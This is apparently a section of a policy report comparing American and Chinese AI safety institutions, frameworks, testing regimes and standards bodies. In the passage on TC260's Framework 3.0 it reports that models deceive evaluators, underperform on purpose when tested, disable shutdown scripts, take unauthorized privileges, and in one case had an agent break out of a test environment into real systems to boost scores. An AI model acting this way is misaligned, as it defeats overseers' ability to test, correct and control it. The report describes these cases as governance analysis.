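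The filtering lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering canceled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. UK AISI still found the released model about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Mythos 5.

Filtering is harder to undo than refusals in an open-weight model, because a user can train away a refusal fairly easily but has to supply missing knowledge from somewhere else. OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Gleave considers the method among the most promising for open weights. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it. A developer that removed all of that knowledge would have a poor coding model, and coding brings in a large share of AI companies'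 revenue.

### Promises, frameworks and published tests

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that the early frameworks set conditions for halting development if protections were inadequate. A framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, though the company can usually change those promises.

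At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's list of 12 included nine of the 11 American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other three were Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea. None of the three Chinese signatories was on the list.

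Some American developers have published safety frameworks with weak or conditional commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta's threshold for taking action was too high and that xAI had set numerical limits without saying what would happen if a model exceeded them. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

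The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development under certain conditions. But a few months later, in November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until January.

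A company can therefore act more cautiously than its written policy requires. The weaker policy still matters, because outsiders have less reason to expect the same caution next time, when stopping may mean giving up more. American companies also now have less freedom to stay silent, because a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviews the law's first year.

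Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's first detailed safety framework in 2025. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. Under the framework, developers must add protection and limit access when a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or release when it crosses a red line. In the laboratory's own tests, no recent model crossed a red line. The framework is not binding on companies, but it gave Chinese developers a template to copy.

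DeepSeek's new risk policy of December 2026 refers to the red lines in the framework's second version and requires separate approval for online services and for open weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek must test any model it plans to publish without the guardrails of its online service. The policy sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk (Liu, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, 2026).

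| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Further analysis against the red lines, strict protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a wide margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and committee approval |

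The tiers make sense as a measure of how much danger a new release adds, since a model weaker than those already available adds little. But they depend on what competitors have released, so once another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can treat an equally dangerous one as L1 and skip the committee. If every developer used this rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve. The red lines are supposed to prevent that, but they can do so only if they stay fixed. The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own managers and staff, who may find it hard to block an important release.

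Other Chinese companies are also disclosing more. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, which included tests of frontier risks by outside organizations. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include such tests. Until then, Chinese developers had published safety results for only a few percent of their models.

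People in China's AI industry often explain the shortage of company safety frameworks by saying that setting rules is the government's job. This fits the Chinese system, in which a company needs official approval to launch a chatbot and gains little by announcing stricter standards than its regulator's. American companies face no comparable national rules, so they have more reason to write their own.

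The explanation works best for political content and consumer protection, where Chinese rules are detailed. It works less well for catastrophic risks, which official tests have covered less thoroughly. For example, CAICT's safety benchmark includes questions about whether a model seeks power, but ChinAI found that the results published for early 2025 covered only false statements. The explanation also doesn't excuse Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had promised in the Seoul commitments to write their own frameworks.

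## The government institutes that test AI

The United States has one small government office that tests frontier models. It depends on AI companies' consent and can't block a release. China divides the same work among several bodies. State research institutes run tests, the internet regulator decides whether a chatbot may launch, and a network of institutions deals with foreign counterparts. The regulator's reviews mostly concern the content AI services produce for the public.

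The table compares CAISI, the American office, with three Chinese bodies: the network CnAISDA, the think tank CAICT and the regulator, the CAC.

| | CAISI | CnAISDA | CAICT | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test models for national security risks, support industry, track foreign AI | Represent Chinese institutions in international work on AI safety | Research, testing and standards under the industry ministry | Regulate online content and AI services |
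| Legal power over companies | None | None | None of its own | Can refuse to let a public service launch |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five American companies | Only through its members | Companies can submit models | Reviews services before launch |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | Its members' own staff | No public figure for AI safety | No public figure for AI safety |
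| Budget | $10 million a year appropriated | None of its own | No public figure for AI safety | No public figure for AI safety |
| Publications | Assessments of Chinese models, guidance on testing | Mostly its members' own | Test results and risk reports | Lists of approved services |
| Foreign partners | The British institute and an international network | Seeks contact with foreign institutes | UN telecommunications agency | Other governments |

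### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of writing guidelines, engaging with civil society and "working in lockstep with our allies" when she announced the institute's leaders, according to the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models.

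The US AI Safety Institute's survival was in doubt soon after President Trump took office. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. The institute's staff had also not been invited to the Paris summit that month.

The administration kept the institute but changed its name and purpose in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be industry's main point of contact in the government and would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't among the examples, although the center has since published work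 on a closely related problem, AI agents that cheat in tests.

By early November 2026, the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes its duties in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name uses the administration's preferred term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Nearly all the office's reports on models carry its previous name, CAISI.

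### Three heads in three months

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The Daily Signal initially reported that Burns would leave the center altogether, but later withdrew that statement.

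Chris Fall replaced him in late April and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only at the end of June, also took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still hadn't named one in November.

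CAISI's access to unreleased models grew. In May, it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a web page about the three new agreements, but the testing continued.

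Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The account, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with a year in which most of the important decisions about frontier models were made outside CAISI.

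### Who decides about a dangerous American model

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the leading role to the security agencies. It followed the alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
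2. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA director isn't required to consult it before classifying a model. The order also states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

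Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely after the administration agreed in July.

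In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in all but name and argues that OpenAI's consent meant little after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner is a critic of the administration, but his central point doesn't depend on that, because OpenAI itself said publicly that the government had asked for the delay. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such cases in August, but it still hadn't published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

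The American government can stop a release through export controls and pressure, with or without test results from CAISI. A company facing such action can't read the rules in advance, whereas Chinese companies have a published standard to prepare for. Chinese officials still have discretion in applying that standard.

### The halt in publishing

A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented the order.

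The best-known protest came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, who asked the White House in a letter of June 26 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports help outside researchers and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He was the letter's only signatory. Several senators signed a separate letter asking for information about the voluntary framework.

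CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and, with the British institute, one of Kimi K3 on July 23. The second gave defenders a little warning, because it appeared four days before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and newer guidance on handling incidents during training and on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping.

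The unpublished results seem to be mostly for American models. All the assessments of individual models on that list since the 2025 renaming are of Chinese models. CAISI still tests unreleased American models under its agreements, but the public learns little about the results beyond what the developers choose to report.

Reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and its DeepSeek evaluation that September covered the question. In August 2026, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the latest evaluations no longer included such findings (Khanna 2026). The omission is a small loss for people worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it matters more to Congress, which wants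 to know what users learn from Chinese models.

### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 financial year. A federal technology fund has also lent it $10 million over two years, bringing the year's total to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computers or outside experts.

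The British institute, UK AISI, is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press describes CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

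CAISI's supporters differ widely on how much it needs:

| Budget or proposal | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation and loan | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Just Security | $60 million |
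| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte | Close to $100 million |

The lower of the two Institute for Progress estimates would pay for an institute that runs basic tests and writes basic standards, with little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The higher estimate would pay for one that carries out everything in the AI Action Plan, including tests for hidden backdoors and close work with the intelligence agencies. Even the president's request, which the administration prepared before Mythos appeared, would pay for little more than the minimum.

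The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That figure looks too high. Federal spending is about four times British public spending, so the equivalent would be nearer $350 million, which is still far more than the United States spends on its institute.

A larger budget has support in both Congress and the White House. Obernolte, a Republican, has sponsored legislation to give CAISI a basis in law, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. But a House rule capped the bill at $20 million.

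Money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. UK AISI, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers, yet it seems to have more influence. It works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. These documents may understate CAISI's work, since the companies or the government could have kept its findings confidential. CAISI has some well-regarded technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who led work on alignment at OpenAI.

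### Safety reports that are also about competition

The Commerce Department has been open about the two purposes of CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Since 2025, the center's mandate has included evaluating "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and "the state of international AI competition". The center must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The 2027 budget request gives evaluations of Chinese models as one reason for more money.

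The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered both safety and market competition. Its tests of jailbreaks and agent hijacking would be useful to a hospital in any country considering the model, while its price comparison and download counts concern market share. Lutnick drew a commercial lesson from the evaluation, and NIST quotes him as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Two months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* opened with that model's rank among Chinese models.

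Mixing safety with other aims affects which tests the public sees, though it doesn't make the results wrong. A program concerned only with safety would also publish assessments of American models with weak safeguards, such as the Grok model that FAR.AI jailbroke for less than $60.

There is still a good safety argument for concentrating on Chinese models. American developers publish long accounts of their own tests, whereas Chinese developers have usually published little. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, cites this imbalance to argue for faster public testing of Chinese models. The article also calls for export controls to "degrade" Chinese AI developers and for using test results as evidence for restricting their products. Under this proposal, the same tests would be used both to protect users and to weaken competitors.

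The article also contains the best evidence that political leaders can hold back safety findings on any subject. The author, who led American diplomacy on AI at the time, saw the institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

### China's network

A group of leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. In English it is called an association for "safety and development", but its Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development first, and "network" describes its organization better than "association" does.

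CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Each keeps its own employees, budget and superiors. If a foreign institute proposes a joint test, one of the members has to supply the people and computers. CnAISDA can draw on far more expertise than CAISI, which has a few dozen employees, but it cannot order its members to do anything.

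This arrangement suited China, where several bodies already did parts of the job. In 2024, the think tank IAPS had looked for Chinese counterparts to the foreign institutes and found several candidates, with different strengths in research, standards and diplomacy. Choosing one of them would have favored one ministry or city over the others.

Observers disagree about whether CnAISDA can speak for China. Those who see it as a credible representative cite the people involved. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua heads an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and two co-authors studied the network in 2025 and saw its main function as representing China abroad.

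The doubts about CnAISDA concern its authority. It has no public legal mandate to negotiate, and it can't require a company to hand over a model or accept a test result. A foreign official might reach an understanding with Yao or Xue and then find that the CAC or the industry ministry had different plans. The members' expertise is probably enough for exchanging test methods, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model would need a ministry's backing.

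CAISI has a similar weakness. Its staff can agree with their British colleagues on a testing method, but in 2026 they couldn't promise that the White House would let them publish the results.

### CAICT and the other testers

CAICT does more of the regular testing than any other Chinese government body. It runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies signed the safety pledge of December 2024. Companies can also ask CAICT to assess their products, and they can use a good result in their marketing.

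In 2024, CAICT and the alliance launched a safety benchmark that they rerun on new models. It covers forbidden content, data protection and ethics, but the published results, such as the early 2025 figures on false statements, have been narrower.

Outsiders can learn about common failures across the industry from results like these, but the results are less useful for judging whether a particular frontier model could cause a catastrophe. CAISI and UK AISI try to judge that when they give a model a 32-step network attack to complete. Shanghai AI Laboratory's studies of frontier risks are closer to that kind of test, but the laboratory also builds models and so has an interest in how Chinese AI performs.

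CAICT's parent ministry is responsible for the growth of Chinese industry, and CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote American business. Either institute may therefore find it awkward to announce that its country's most successful product is unsafe. Because of the Commerce Department's role, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon.

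### Approval before launch

The CAC has the strongest legal power of these bodies. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice that includes nearly every general chatbot. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

For the provincial and national reviews, a company submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. Officials also carry out their own checks. TC260's 2024 requirements set the pass marks:

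| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The third test is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. The sample sizes are also reasonable for measuring ordinary behavior, since with 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

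For rare and very serious failures, the same test is nearly useless. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10,000 questions. The chance that 1,000 questions miss it is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90

so the model would show no sign of the problem nine times out of ten. Even if the failure did appear, one bad answer in 1,000 wouldn't lower the score enough to matter. A tester looking for such failures has to search for them deliberately, with jailbreaks and expert attackers, instead of sampling from a fixed bank.

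The interim measures also give the CAC no power over companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, even though the risk of losing control may be greatest in such cases. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and let it run as an agent on the company's own computers before any official sees it. CAISI's agreements cover models before release, but they are voluntary, and the developer decides when to share. Neither system gives the government a legal right to test a model as soon as it exists.

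### The international network

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members share methods and have published advice on measuring AI systems.

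China is not a member of the network. CnAISDA is an obvious Chinese counterpart for it, but joining would raise the question of which government bodies CnAISDA could make commitments for. It would also put Chinese testers in a group whose leading member calls their country an adversary.

An article in Just Security proposes that close partners within the network regularly test Chinese models together, partly to make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any later restrictions as protectionism. It suggests including India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan, but not China. If the network did this, Chinese membership would become almost impossible, because China would be helping to collect evidence against its own companies.

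Exclusion harms safety by making it harder for institutes to compare their testing methods. Two institutes can get different results from the same model because they gave it different tools or amounts of time, and they can discover this only through such a comparison. Chinese and Western testers can still compare methods through published papers, and Chinese experts have helped with the International AI Safety Report, for which governments nominate advisers. But those channels are slower than running a test together, as the British and American institutes did within a week of Kimi K3's release.

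Cooperation between the existing members isn't guaranteed either. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access to American models on which it has built its reputation, and CAISI would have to do much more of that testing alone.

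## Writing the standards

Chinese AI safety standards are often detailed, and the regulator can require companies to meet them before launching a product. American AI standards are voluntary and mostly concern how companies manage risk. They gain force only when customers, state legislatures or the companies adopt them. Neither country can pass a text alone in the international committees that write AI standards.

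### How a voluntary document gains force

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. A standard for AI safety might define a jailbreak, describe how to test a model's resistance to jailbreaks, or set a minimum score on that test. Committees of companies, researchers and officials write most standards, and companies are usually free to ignore them.

In practice, a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid. A company may need to follow it to make its products work with other companies' products. A government may refuse to buy products that don't meet it, or a legislature may refer to it in a law. Auditors also certify companies against some standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organizations manage AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for dealing with risk, but it doesn't show that the company's model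 would refuse to help build a weapon.

### From a Chinese draft to a condition for launch

China's interim measures of August 2023 required a security assessment for chatbots but didn't define a passing result. To fill this gap, TC260 published draft requirements that October and a final technical document with pass marks at the end of February 2024. Officials could then use the final document in their reviews.

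TC260 also took the requirements through the slower procedure for national standards, which includes a public comment period. The resulting standard took effect on November 1, 2025. Its number begins with GB/T, short for *guobiao* (national standard) and *tuijian* (recommended). It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would find it hard to get a chatbot approved.

Chinese documents on AI safety therefore differ in legal force, and their titles don't always make the difference clear.

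| Type of document | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026 | Binding |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Labels for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Security requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary, but regulators rely on it |
| TC260 practice guide | Draft guide to using the agent OpenClaw safely | Advice |
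| TC260 framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Advice, and a basis for later standards |

In China, ministries issue the binding rules, and standards bodies often supply the details afterward. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. CAICT and another standards institute then announced plans for standards on review procedures and the skills reviewers need, as AI Safety in China reported.

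### An American framework and the states

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Congress called for it in a law enacted in January 2021. NIST asked for comments that July, published two drafts in 2022 and released version 1.0 in January 2023.

NIST divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted a program to read X-rays would first make someone responsible for it (govern). The hospital would then work out which patients the program might fail (map), test it on such patients (measure) and decide whether to use it (manage). NIST doesn't specify how accurate the program must be, whereas the Chinese requirements specify how many of a chatbot's answers must be acceptable.

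In July 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

Federal law doesn't require companies to follow either document, but some states give them a reason to. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defense against some claims if they substantially follow the companion document or a comparable framework. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, offered a similar defense. California's law instead requires frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into the safety frameworks they publish.

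This route depends on the states keeping their laws. As the *AI Governance Handbook* notes, a December 2025 executive order targeted state laws that obstruct federal AI policy.

Companies also copy from one another and from templates. METR (2025) wrote a template safety framework that combines requirements from California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An American developer that adopted the whole template would be following some European rules at home, even though no American agency had written a standard.

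### Three versions of China's framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists risks, technical countermeasures and management measures.

| Version | Published | What it added on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 9, 2024 | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; AI that copies itself or seeks power |
| 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | Criminal use of open-weight models; a principle on preventing loss of control; grading of risks |
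| 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | Agents that escape from tests or resist shutdown; cyberattacks by agents acting on their own; AI that improves itself |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already dealt substantially with frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. It was also meant for readers abroad. Its English text presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and international organizations.

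Version 2.0 kept the same structure but classified risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the warning in version 2.0 that criminals could train malicious models from open ones a significant development. But it found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 said little more than that developers should better assess how security flaws spread from one model to another.

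The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has the most detail on AI systems acting against people's wishes. It warns that models may take system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and of others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face.

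In the framework, "loss of control" clearly refers to the behavior of machines, as these examples help show. One of its principles repeats almost exactly the measures Xi had listed in Shanghai two months earlier for keeping AI under human control, and in the same paragraph TC260 calls for preventing agents from getting out of control. This counts against the cynical reading of Xi's speech, though Chinese officials may still use the phrase elsewhere to refer to control of information.

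In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The committee also calls for research on common guidelines for catastrophic risks. Even so, it describes AI development as the "first priority" in the same opening statement of principles.

In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges the familiar drawbacks of open models but also criticizes closed ones, because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them.

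Some of the framework is openly political. TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" as a supply chain risk, in the same chapter as data poisoning and attacks on model weights. An American company could still use the advice on agents, but this complaint would make it harder for an American official to endorse the whole document.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 organized the drafting of the framework under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. The CAC's involvement gives companies a reason to read the framework closely even though it isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

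### The working group under Zhou Bowen

TC260 created an AI safety working group, WG9, on March 20, 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and his deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a national testing center for information security. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the new group as a sign that safety has become a higher priority. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9, so it is well informed about the group but has a stake in its success.

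At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring international recognition of test results. TC260's six priorities for 2026, published days later, are more immediate: risk grading for AI applications, assessment of organizations' security capabilities, humanlike services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but none of the priorities is specifically about weapons or self-improving AI.

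The plans for agents are the most developed. TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to agents' perception, planning, memory and actions. AI Safety in China found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 proposed eight new standards and made six of them priorities for the next one or two years. The first is likely to be a general security framework for agents.

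Practice guides can appear sooner. The draft guide to OpenClaw covers everything from installation to removal. For a guide on AI web browsers, TC260 allowed two weeks of public comment, from July 29 to August 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). A short consultation helps the committee keep up with new products, but it gives outside researchers little time to find mistakes.

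### The American plan for agents

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. ANSI is a private organization that represents the United States in international standards work.

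The stated goals combine security and competition. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to helping people adopt agents with confidence "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". CAISI's 2025 mandate more explicitly told the center to ensure American dominance of international standards.

CAISI began by asking developers, users and security researchers for examples of weaknesses in agents and ways to measure them. It plans to use the answers in voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence government purchasing and the supervision of regulated businesses, and advises its clients to help shape them early. That is sensible advice for a bank, but the organizations with the most to lose from strict standards also have a strong reason to take part.

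Both countries are working on some of the same technical problems, including how a website can tell whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. NIST took comments on a concept paper about agent identity until April 2, 2026, and TC260 puts misuse of identities and permissions first among its risks for agents.

A company may settle such questions before either government does. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. AI Safety in China reported that by the spring of 2026, Chinese drafters were working on an industry standard for using the protocol securely. The American protocol became part of Chinese standards work because people were already using it.

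### Votes and positions in the international bodies

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42. It belongs to two organizations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, which choose whether to participate fully or only observe. Under ISO's general rules, a standard passes through these main stages:

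1. A national body or another eligible group proposes a project. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and in a large committee at least five must promise to take part.
2. A working group of experts writes the draft. The committee appoints its leader, called a convenor.
3. The national bodies comment and vote. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count.

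ISO gives each national member one vote, whatever the size of its economy or AI industry. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 11 votes can stop it. To block a text, the United States or China would need ten other members to vote with it. Approved standards are recommendations that members are free to ignore.

Writing a standard often takes about three years. That is reasonable for definitions and management procedures, but a standard that named particular hacking tests could be obsolete by the time it was published.

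Leading a committee or working group gives a country more influence than its single vote. A convenor runs the discussions and helps decide when a draft is ready. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, which organizes the committee's work. Around 2020, five countries each had one convenor:

| SC 42 working group | Convenor's country |
|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
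| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computational approaches | China |

By this count, China, the United States and Ireland were equal. But the Irish convenor's group, on trustworthiness, was the closest to safety, and its subjects included risk management and robustness. The count also leaves out the American secretariat, which under ISO's rules nominates the committee's chair. The first chair of SC 42, Wael William Diab, worked at the time for the Chinese company Huawei, so his position could be credited to the United States based on the secretariat or to China based on his employer.

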